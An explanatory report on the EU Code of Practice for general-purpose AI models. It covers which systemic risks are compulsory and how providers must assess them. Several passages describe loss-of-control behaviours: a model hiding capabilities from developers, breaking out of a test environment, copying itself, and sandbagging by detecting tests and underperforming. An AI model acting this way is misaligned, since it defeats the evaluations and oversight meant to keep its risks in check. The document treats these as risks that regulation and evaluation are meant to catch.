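- **The legal definition:** the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact.
- **The nature of the harm:** it can arrive faster than people can respond, set off further harms, be very hard to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people.
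- **Practice:** major international frameworks recognise the risk, providers can assess it or could reasonably learn to, and someone has already shown how to assess at least some aspects of it.

The drafters set no pass mark and published no scores for individual risks. Two candidates show how the considerations work.

Biological weapons, part of the CBRN category, meet nearly all of these criteria. A frontier model may give a would-be attacker much more help than a weaker model would, so the risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities. An epidemic would spread within weeks, overwhelm hospitals and disrupt trade. The deaths would be irreversible, and a handful of people might be enough to cause them. Existing practice also covered these risks. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, one of the frameworks the drafters cited, lists CBRN risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had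 published tests of their models' biological knowledge by 2024.

Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are a harder case. The drafters had asked about them in the first draft, along with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. One person can do a lot of harm quickly, making hundreds of images in an afternoon, and the harm is hard to reverse because victims can rarely get rid of every copy. Testing is comparatively easy, since a provider can check how often its model refuses such requests. But free image generators could already make these pictures in 2022, so the most advanced models may add little to the danger. If "specific" means a higher risk than in less advanced models, this risk doesn't meet the first condition, however serious the harm. The drafters placed it among the "additional risks" in the second draft, and it never reached the compulsory list.

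The practical considerations favoured risks that companies were already studying. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, which is very close to the Code's final list. The drafters may have reached the same conclusions independently, but a risk that no developer had worked on would have had a weaker case for inclusion.

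Unprecedented harms are the least likely to have an established test, but the drafters asked only whether someone had assessed "aspects" of a risk. For example, nobody could measure the overall chance that people would lose control of a model, but evaluators had begun to test whether models could copy themselves to other computers.

The drafters removed the practical considerations in the third draft, reasoning that they might change over time and depend on each signatory's circumstances. The final text ranks the remaining considerations, with the three elements of the Act's definition classed as "essential". One of these elements, spread across the value chain, was missing from the second draft's considerations.

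Six other characteristics are only "contributing". Four are the ones about speed, chain reactions, irreversibility and small numbers of actors. The other two are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and that it grows with the model's reach. A slow harm can therefore still be systemic. Speed and reach can strengthen the case for including a risk, but a risk that isn't specific to high-impact capabilities can't be systemic.

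### What happened to automated AI research

In the first draft, automated AI research was a category of its own. The drafters were concerned that if models did the work of AI researchers, development could accelerate greatly and produce new models that nobody had predicted. Five weeks later, they had moved it under "loss of human oversight" as an example and also included it in the list of capabilities that could give rise to risk.

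The drafters didn't explain this change, but it fits their point that capabilities are not risks. The ability to do AI research is a capability, and the first draft was vague about the harm it could cause. Merging the two categories also avoided some duplication, since one of the main ways people might lose control is through a model that can improve itself.

The merger lost some of the original concern. A company might use a thousand copies of a model to design its successor, while staff approve every step and can stop the work at any time. Nobody has lost control, but the successor might arrive before the company has adequate tests or safeguards for it. The first draft clearly covered this case. The third draft still covered much of it, because its definition of loss of control included autonomous research that could produce new systemic-risk models "without adequate risk mitigations".

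In the final text, "autonomously creating or improving AI models" is only one way loss of control may come about. The ability to automate AI research remains on the list of risk sources, so providers should consider it when looking for systemic risks. But acceleration of AI research under human control isn't a compulsory category, so a provider would have to assess it separately only if the provider identified it as a systemic risk.

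OpenAI did the opposite at about the same time. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, making AI self-improvement one of three tracked categories and removing persuasion from the list. Experts and companies evidently still disagreed about which risks to include when the drafters settled on their four categories.

### From five categories to four

The third draft removed one more category, large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They added that other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the serious risks they had left out.

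Discrimination joined privacy, major accidents, financial stability and others on a list of risks "for potential consideration". The measure required signatories to select for assessment any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee their model posing, provided the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. They could dismiss a listed risk if they had grounds to, but the list was less optional than it sounded from its title and a note about risks that providers "may choose" to assess.

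The final text is somewhat firmer. Signatories "will draw upon" a list of examples when they compile the risks that might apply to their model. The drafters added concentration of power and public mental health to that list. They also expanded the capabilities that can be sources of risk to include those that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

In their closing statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs said that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints". They didn't say which parts of the text they meant. They also recommended a review about every two years and emergency updates in exceptional cases.

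### Why the performance indicators disappeared

The drafters originally planned to attach key performance indicators to the Code's measures so that the AI Office could check whether a company had kept its promises. One sample indicator in the second draft was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another was the percentage of risk levels not yet reached for which the company had estimated when it would reach them.

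These figures are easy to collect and easy to satisfy without making anything safer. A company that had identified ten risks could score 100% on the first indicator by setting ten limits so high that no model would ever reach them. In the third draft, the drafters called this "specification gaming" and gave it as the reason for removing many of the indicators. They objected to an indicator based on hours of engineering work because it didn't suit some companies' size and structure and wouldn't have been sufficient anyway. They told participants not to expect indicators in the final Code and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

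The AI Office therefore has to read and judge each company's reasoning. This is harder to game than a percentage, but it takes more expertise and makes companies harder to compare. The third draft made comparison harder still by also dropping the idea that companies should define levels of risk on a common scale.

### Did the list belong in the Code at all?

In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that the list of risks and some of the criteria "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. It argued that "systemic risk" is a basic concept of the AI Act that all providers must apply in the same way, whether or not they sign a code.

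The choice between putting the list in guidelines and putting it in the Code mattered. Guidelines would have set out the Commission's own view of which risks count, for every provider, and the Commission could have revised them by itself. Outside experts wrote the Code's list, and companies have to sign any update before it applies to them. However, the Act calls for a code to identify the types of systemic risk, so moving the list to guidelines would have left the Code without one of its intended parts.

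The European Commission never moved the list of risks into its guidance. The topics it announced for the planned guidance in March 2025 included the definition of a general-purpose model, the position of companies that modify one, and the exemption for open-source models. The Commission did not mention a list of risks, though it left room for "other elements".

The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. It quotes the definition of systemic risk and explains at length how a model enters or leaves the stricter class, but doesn't list the risks. It says the guidelines cover the scope of the duties, and leaves specific measures to codes of practice. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, called the lack of an exhaustive list or method unsurprising.

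The guidelines contain two hints about how the European Commission understands systemic risk. The Commission paraphrases systemic risks as risks "specific to the most advanced" models, which supports the narrow reading that the Code's drafters preferred. It also rejects the argument that a provider can take a model out of the stricter class by adding safeguards. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards count only toward the provider's duty to reduce them.

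The Code's list may still affect companies that haven't signed. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission suggests that they carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with those in an approved code. A non-signatory that had never assessed loss of control, for example, would find that omission in the analysis and have to justify it to the AI Office.

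## Why is discrimination not one of the four categories?

The drafters removed discrimination from the Code's compulsory list in March 2025. Signatories must still look for risks of discrimination, but they may conclude that a model poses none that count as systemic under the Act.

### What the category covered

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to mean risks from "model propensities", a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. In one of its two examples, organisations might use models widely for high-stakes automated decisions and so discriminate illegally against large numbers of people. In the other, developers might build many products on one model and pass its discriminatory patterns on to all of them.

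Two notes narrowed the category. They excluded the lawful exercise of freedom of expression and of the arts and sciences, so a model that wrote lines for a bigoted character in a novel would not count. They also excluded intentional misuse. The category would therefore cover an employer who asked a model for the ten best candidates and unknowingly received a biased selection, but not one who told it to reject every woman.

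CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal" when it commented on the first draft, but the drafters kept both.

CDT Europe feared that "large-scale" would lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, the people the right to non-discrimination mainly exists to protect. Suppose ten million people apply for jobs through tools built on one model. If a bias lowers the chance of an interview by one percentage point for five million women, they would get 50,000 fewer interviews. If another lowers it by 50 points for a minority of 10,000 people, they would get 5,000 fewer. The first bias eliminates ten times as many interviews, but the second is far worse for each person it affects. In the drafters' defence, the Act itself says that a systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale".

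The word "illegal" causes a problem because nobody knows exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to a model. A model's bias leads to illegal discrimination only when somebody uses the model in a decision that the law covers, and that coverage is uneven. The EU's equality directives, for example, prohibit age discrimination in employment but not in lending. CDT Europe expected providers to respond to this uncertainty with unnecessarily narrow tests. It pointed out that no other category depended on illegality, and proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

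### The case for moving it

The drafters left discrimination out mainly because they thought the list should contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias is much older than frontier models. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, used a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The Dutch government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. The second draft had strengthened the objection to including discrimination by tying the category to propensities, while the Act's definition refers to capabilities.

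Another argument was that the harm depends on how people use a model. The same bias may do no harm in a tool that summarises weather reports and a great deal in one that sorts job applications. The company that builds the recruitment tool knows who applies, what task the model performs and whether a person checks the result, but the model's provider usually knows none of this.

The drafters also relied on other laws to deal with some of the risks they had removed. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms.

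Opponents of the change also saw a political motive. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, took it as a sign that the drafting process was giving way to corporate interests. They reported that someone at a workshop for civil society had argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Two of the three had taken part in the drafting process, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer. Not all of industry supported the new list, however. Hugging Face criticised the compulsory risks in the first and third drafts, and argued that companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

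### The campaign to restore it

Opponents of the change first cited Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, under which developers should consider the same risks. Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account. This shows that the legislators had discrimination in mind, but a recital can't override the definition in Article 3(65).

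Their second argument was the broad reading, under which wide adoption makes discrimination systemic. A biased model may disadvantage the same applicant at every company that uses it. The Act's lead negotiators took the same position in a March 2025 open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner. The letter is good evidence of what they had wanted, but a court would probably give more weight to the adopted text.

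Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues applied the narrow reading to DeepSeek's R1 model, in which researchers had found harmful bias. By DeepSeek's account, R1 took too little computation to meet the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its number of users. If the Commission did so and DeepSeek then signed the Code, they argued, the company would not have to address that bias.

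CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found a tension within the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a case of discrimination without ever having assessed the risk of it. The reporting duty shows that the legislators expected these providers to deal with harm to rights, but it doesn't prove that discrimination is a systemic risk, because the Act defines "serious incident" and "systemic risk" differently.

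In late March 2025, sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, sent Virkkunen a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They feared that independent evaluators would examine only the risks that providers had chosen, and that companies building on the models would receive less information about the rest. They also replied to a claim that the shorter list would ease compliance because it matched safety frameworks that many companies already used. They wrote that all but one of the frameworks the drafters had cited made no serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. If so, matching the list to those frameworks would have carried the omission over into the Code.

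The letter gave equal prominence to child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which the third draft also placed on the secondary list. The argument that harm depends on use is weaker here, because the image itself is harmful. Also, only the model's provider can apply some of the remedies. Researchers were able to find abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public dataset for training image generators, because anyone could search it. Most developers keep their training data private, so nobody else can check or clean it.

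### What the final text requires

The campaign did not restore the category. But the final text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory to look for five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

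*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also lists "discriminatory bias" among the propensities that can be a source of systemic risk. Its definition of harmful manipulation, a compulsory category, mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as a campaign that deceives members of one ethnic group. A biased recruitment tool would not normally fall under that definition, because it isn't designed to influence the applicant.

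Signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for risks. The only change is that a full assessment of discrimination now depends on what they find, rather than being required in every case. Critics often described discrimination's new status as "optional", which is therefore not quite right.

### How a provider could rule it out

Under the Code, a signatory lists risks that could be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which of them its model poses. For discrimination, the decision probably depends on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, a condition the Code treats as essential.

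Suppose a provider puts non-discrimination on its list. It writes 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and asks its new model and a much weaker one to choose between the CVs in each pair. An unbiased model would choose each group in about 50% of pairs. The weaker model chooses one group in 54% of pairs and the new model in 53%. The provider concludes that its model is biased, but no more than models anyone could already use. If "specific" means a higher risk than in weaker models, the risk is not systemic and the analysis can stop.

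If a provider concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the Code does not require it to produce risk scenarios, model evaluations, outside testing or acceptance criteria for discrimination. This gives the provider an incentive to reach that conclusion, which takes a few pages to document, because finding a systemic risk creates months of work. CDT thought the third draft actively discouraged providers from assessing such risks for this reason. The final text keeps the same test.

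The conclusion would be harder to defend if a more advanced model posed a greater risk of discrimination than older ones. CDT cited 2024 research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the speakers' character and likely jobs. Larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. A provider with such a result could hardly say that advanced capabilities made no difference. A model that can run a whole recruitment process by itself might also pose a greater risk than older models, even if it were no more biased, because employers could hand over many more decisions to it.

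Signatories must interpret the list of risks in good faith and report their assessment process to the AI Office, which can reject the reasoning. They must also take account of relevant information that the AI Office publishes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" beside the four categories, but doesn't mention discrimination or explain when such a threat is systemic. A provider could therefore still defend its conclusion if it had made a careful comparison, but not if it had never examined the risk.

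### Why bias is hard to measure in a model

Developers often test for bias with sets of questions. In BBQ, a well-known set, the model is given a short text about two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asked which of them struggled with a phone app. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A model that keeps choosing the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. Other questions supply the missing fact and test whether the model answers correctly even when the fact contradicts the stereotype.

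A model can learn to pass such tests and still be biased in less obvious ways. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted a method that psychologists use on people who deny being prejudiced. They asked eight models to pair words with social groups and to make small decisions about members of those groups. Models that appeared fair on standard tests still produced widespread stereotypes, such as links between race and crime or between gender and science.

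Testing a model on CVs comes closer to real use, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi, 2025) used more than 330,000 real job advertisements and asked several mid-sized open models to choose between equally qualified men and women. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) tested larger commercial and open models, which showed little bias in simple tests that included an instruction to be fair. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black applicants. An employer could not use a single bias score from either study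 to predict even which group its own tool was likely to disadvantage.

The employer's choices also change the size of the effect. Suppose a model scores applicants from two equally qualified groups, with an average of 50 for group A and 48 for group B, and a standard deviation of 10 in each. The bias is two points in every case, but its consequences depend on the score needed for an interview:

| Score needed | Share of A interviewed | Share of B interviewed | B's chance relative to A's |
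|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 42% | 84% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 61% |

A bank might use the model only to extract figures from payslips and leave the lending decision to a separate formula. The model could still cause discrimination by misreading foreign documents more often, and a test that only changes applicants' names would not detect this. A model that assesses applicants might also respond to postcodes closely associated with ethnicity without mentioning ethnicity.

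These difficulties support the drafters' view that discrimination is best tested in the finished product. But they don't fully justify treating discrimination differently from the four compulsory categories. Nobody can reliably translate a model's score on a virology test into the probability of an epidemic either, and the Code still requires signatories to estimate that risk. Discrimination, by contrast, happens often enough for researchers to compare their predictions with actual decisions.

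### Does other law fill the gap?

The AI Act itself is the most relevant of the laws the drafters cited. Its high-risk rules cover recruitment and credit scoring, and require providers of those systems to examine their data for bias and manage risks to fundamental rights. The Code does not guarantee an assessment of discrimination, and these rules were supposed to make one less necessary, but the Omnibus has since postponed them to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

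CDT doubted that the high-risk rules would be enough even if they took effect on time. A system provider has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information, and CDT argued that bias from the underlying model would escape this duty. That is overstated, because the provider of a recruitment tool can hide applicants' names, test the results or switch to another model. But it usually can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. CDT also noted that the draft Code did not require model providers to tell system providers how they had checked the training data for bias.

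The other three laws help less. The GDPR restricts some fully automated decisions about people, but CDT pointed out that whether it applies to a model itself depends on the case. The Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess risks, so it would not cover a model that employers use through ordinary office software. The Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

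The drafters did not name the EU's equality directives, which already prohibit discrimination by employers whether they use AI or not. A rejected applicant can sue, and the employer then has to disprove discrimination, but only if the applicant first obtains facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything. Few applicants would know that a model had ranked them, let alone how it ranked others. Lawsuits can compensate some victims, but they are a poor way to discover a bias that thousands of employers share because they use the same model.

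EU law has moved faster on sexual images than on discrimination. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, exactly a year before the rules on recruitment and credit scoring are due to apply.

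## How does a provider assess a risk category under the Code?

A provider must fully assess each of the four compulsory risk categories, but it can drop discrimination from its assessment after a short analysis. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the steps in Measures 2.1 to 4.2. The provider identifies risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. Then it either goes ahead or adds safeguards and starts again. Measure 1.2 requires at least one full assessment before the model goes on the market, and lighter tests at trigger points during development, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute.

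The provider explains its trigger points and other standing rules in its Framework, which must be final at least two weeks before release. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices align with the Code and California's SB 53.

Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, call the Code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments because it specifies what companies must test, when, and how they must document it. The Code does prescribe the steps, but it leaves most of the methods to the provider, as long as they are "appropriate" and, in many cases, "state of the art".

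### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Measure 2.1 automatically puts the four specified risks on the provider's list. The provider also searches for other risks across the Code's five broad types, which range from risks to public health to risks to society as a whole. In this search, it must consider past incidents and near misses.

Measure 2.2 then requires the provider to develop scenarios, or accounts of how the harm might come about, for every risk on the list. The Code doesn't fix their number or level of detail. Scenarios are useful because a category like "cyber offence" is too broad to test directly. A provider might, for example, imagine a criminal gang without expert programmers that uses a model to find a flaw in software shared by hundreds of hospitals, then locks the hospitals' records and demands a ransom. The provider can then ask whether its model could find such a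 flaw, whether it would refuse to, and whether the gang could get around the refusal.

The result depends strongly on which attackers the provider considers. Uplift is the improvement a model gives attackers over what they could achieve without it. It might be small for a group of experts who could manage the attack anyway, but large for amateurs. A provider that considered only experts could therefore underestimate the risk even if its tests were free of errors.

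### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 helps a provider examine a risk category by listing possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. The capabilities include hacking, long-term planning, using tools and automating AI research. The propensities include "lawlessness", collusion with other models and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. The last group includes the number of users, how easily someone could steal the model or remove its guardrails, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

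These sources require different evidence. Testers measure a capability by setting the model a task and trying to get its best performance. They have to observe the model across many situations to measure a propensity, including situations in which nobody asks for the bad behaviour. The provider can often assess affordances without testing the model, by looking up how many users it has and which tools it can access.

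The appendix doesn't assign the sources to categories, and some belong to more than one. The Code itself names deception under both loss of control and harmful manipulation. Other overlaps follow from the way the harms could occur:

| Source | How it could contribute to one category | How it could contribute to another |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to deceive | Harmful manipulation: the model persuades voters of something false | Loss of control: the model hides what it can do from its developers |
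| Hacking skill | Cyber offence: a gang uses the model to break into hospitals | Loss of control: the model breaks out of its test environment |
| Ability to operate autonomously | Cyber offence: the model attacks many targets without an operator | Loss of control: the model acts for days with nobody checking |
| Vulnerability to theft | CBRN: terrorists remove the safeguards from a stolen copy | Cyber offence: criminals do the same |

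A provider can reuse some results, but the same source of risk may need a separate test for each category. An experiment in which a model tries to change people's opinions reveals little about whether it would deceive its developers. To test for deception, testers might give the model a reason to hide a skill and see whether its score falls.

Deception can also make the assessment unreliable. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A model that did this could make its results look reassuring in all four categories.

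### Gathering evidence

Measure 3.1 requires the provider to collect information that doesn't depend on its own model, from sources such as research, incident databases, market analyses and interviews. For the hospital scenario, it might find out what earlier attacks cost and how much help criminals can already get from free models, because it needs that baseline to estimate uplift.

The provider then tests the model itself under Measure 3.2. The Code's examples of methods include simple question sets and red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing. Other examples are human uplift studies, which usually compare people who have the model with people who don't, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait in order to study it. Part of the testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

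Under Measure 3.3, the provider models the pathways from the model to the harm. In the hospital scenario, the gang has to gain access to the model, defeat its safeguards, find a flaw, break in and prevent the hospitals from restoring their records. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this modelling should inform the design of the tests, even though the Code lists it after them. If finding the flaw would be the hardest part for the gang, for example, the provider should test the model most thoroughly on that skill. The Code allows for this by letting the assessment steps overlap and repeat.

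### What makes an evaluation count

Appendix 3 sets three standards for the tests in a full assessment. One is internal validity, which means the result is accurate for the test itself. Its requirements include a large enough sample and test questions that were not in the training data. If a model solves 3 of 10 hacking tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. If it solves 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21% to 40%.

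External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no defenders might fail against a hospital whose staff notice and respond. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this through peer review or by giving the AI Office the materials it needs to check.

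The tests must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 20% of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt per task will record 20%. But a criminal can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Appendix 3.2 therefore requires testers to match both the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario and the tools the model is likely to have in normal use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging. But no test can prove that elicitation was complete, because someone may later find a better prompt or tool.

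Appendix 3.4 covers the evaluation team and its resources. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Where appropriate, the team must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a model's refusals reveal little about its capabilities. The team also needs enough computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most risks and methods, rather than as a fixed minimum.

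### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires both the provider's own staff and independent outside evaluators to test the model. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in March 2025 that some technology industry bodies had called external risk assessments in the third draft "burdensome". The drafters kept the requirement but allowed exceptions.

A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or on the market. It may also go without them if it searched early but failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is close to the four-week search that interface, a think tank, proposed. A provider that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

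Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. But the Code doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one customer before the evaluator counts as dependent. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October and may still change its views.

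Outside evaluators may also see too little of the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. They could examine things that a short test of a finished model can't reveal, such as records of how the company monitors models it uses internally. The AI Office has yet to decide how much access evaluators should have, for how long, and when a provider could delay publication of the findings. Long periods inside a company might make evaluators less independent, so the AI Office has suggested discussing rotation and cooling-off periods.

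### The shortcut for similar models

A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of its main model would learn little by repeating every test. Appendix 2 lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model" instead. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the risk;
- the model scores no higher on relevant simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
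- nothing else known about the model suggests a material increase in risk.

The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk. A small model that specialises in programming might be no more capable in biology than the reference model but better at hacking, so the provider could use the shortcut for CBRN but not for cyber offence. For a risk that qualifies, the provider can omit outside evaluation both before and after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete what it skipped.

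The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve without an assessment under the Code, if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception was almost unavoidable, because no model could have completed the procedure before it existed. It is of little use for new leading models, which will outscore those of 2025 in most of the dangerous skills, but it could cover cheaper models for years.

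### A worked example

After the tests, Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 gangs a year try the hospital attack and none would succeed without the model. With the model's help and no safeguards, 5% would succeed, so the model adds one successful attack a year. If each successful attack costs EUR 500 million, the expected damage is EUR 500 million a year. Safeguards that stop 90% of these attacks would reduce the expected damage to EUR 50 million a year.

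Both the uplift and the effectiveness of the safeguards could be wrong. If the tests brought out only half of the true uplift, the model would add two attacks a year instead of one. And if criminals found ways around the safeguards, these might stop only 70%. The expected damage each year would then be:

| | Safeguards stop 90% | Safeguards stop 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Model adds one attack a year | EUR 50 million | EUR 150 million |
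| Model adds two attacks a year | EUR 100 million | EUR 300 million |

Together, the two errors multiply the damage by six. The weaker safeguards matter more than the doubled uplift, because a fall from 90% to 70% triples the share of attacks that succeed, from 10% to 30%. The errors may also occur together, since a team that doesn't push the model hard enough in tests will probably miss ways around its safeguards.

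### What the safety margin is for

To allow for such errors, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to apply its criteria for acceptable risk with a safety margin. The margin must account for possible changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include a model that gains capabilities after its assessment, tests that fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, and safeguards that users circumvent. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, only that it must be "appropriate" for the risk.

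Suppose the provider accepts expected damage of up to EUR 100 million a year. If its estimate of EUR 50 million is six times too low, the expected damage is EUR 300 million, three times the limit. To allow for an error of that size, the provider would have to bring the estimate down to about EUR 17 million, which means safeguards that appear to stop 96.7% of attacks rather than 90%.

For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define its own measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can add risk estimates to these tiers, but a limit in euros alone would not be enough. A tier might begin where a model can complete half of a set of difficult hacking tasks without expert help. With a safety margin of 15 percentage points, the provider would apply that tier's safeguards to a model that completes 35%.

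The Code also accepts much less precise estimates than the one above. A provider may rate a risk "moderate" or "critical", or describe its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". This is reasonable when nobody has the data for a meaningful number, as with many harms that have never occurred. But "moderate" could describe both EUR 50 million and EUR 300 million, so the AI Office would struggle to tell whether the margin was large enough. The provider must also judge the overall systemic risk from the model, and the Code doesn't explain how to combine a "moderate" risk with one that is "unlikely" but severe.

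### Proceed, or mitigate and repeat

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. An unfavourable result can therefore stop internal work as well as a launch. The provider must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

The provider may then have to postpone the release, limit who can use the model or withdraw one already on the market. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output, and goes back to identifying risks, though it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. In the hospital example, it would have to test the new safeguards against people trying to defeat them, because the whole case for release depends on the share of attacks they stop.

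### What goes into the Model Report

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also contains:

- a description of the model and how the provider intends it to behave;
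- the risk estimates and all relevant test results, with an explanation of how testers elicited and scored the model;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help an official understand what a test involved but are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model did something alarming in 2% of runs, five samples would have about a 10% chance of including an instance, and 100 samples would have about an 87% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must include any run that was important for understanding a risk.

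Even with this material, officials may struggle to compare providers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and formats for biological risks, and recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. It also finds that providers pay less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which may give approved users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Testing only the public version would miss part of the risk from these programmes.

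Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in the assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and providers largely decide which decisions are "key". Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers don't have to disclose important judgements, such as what makes a test conclusive or when to stop testing, but this is overstated for signatories because of Measure 10.1.

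The public sees much less than the AI Office. Providers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

### When a new assessment is due

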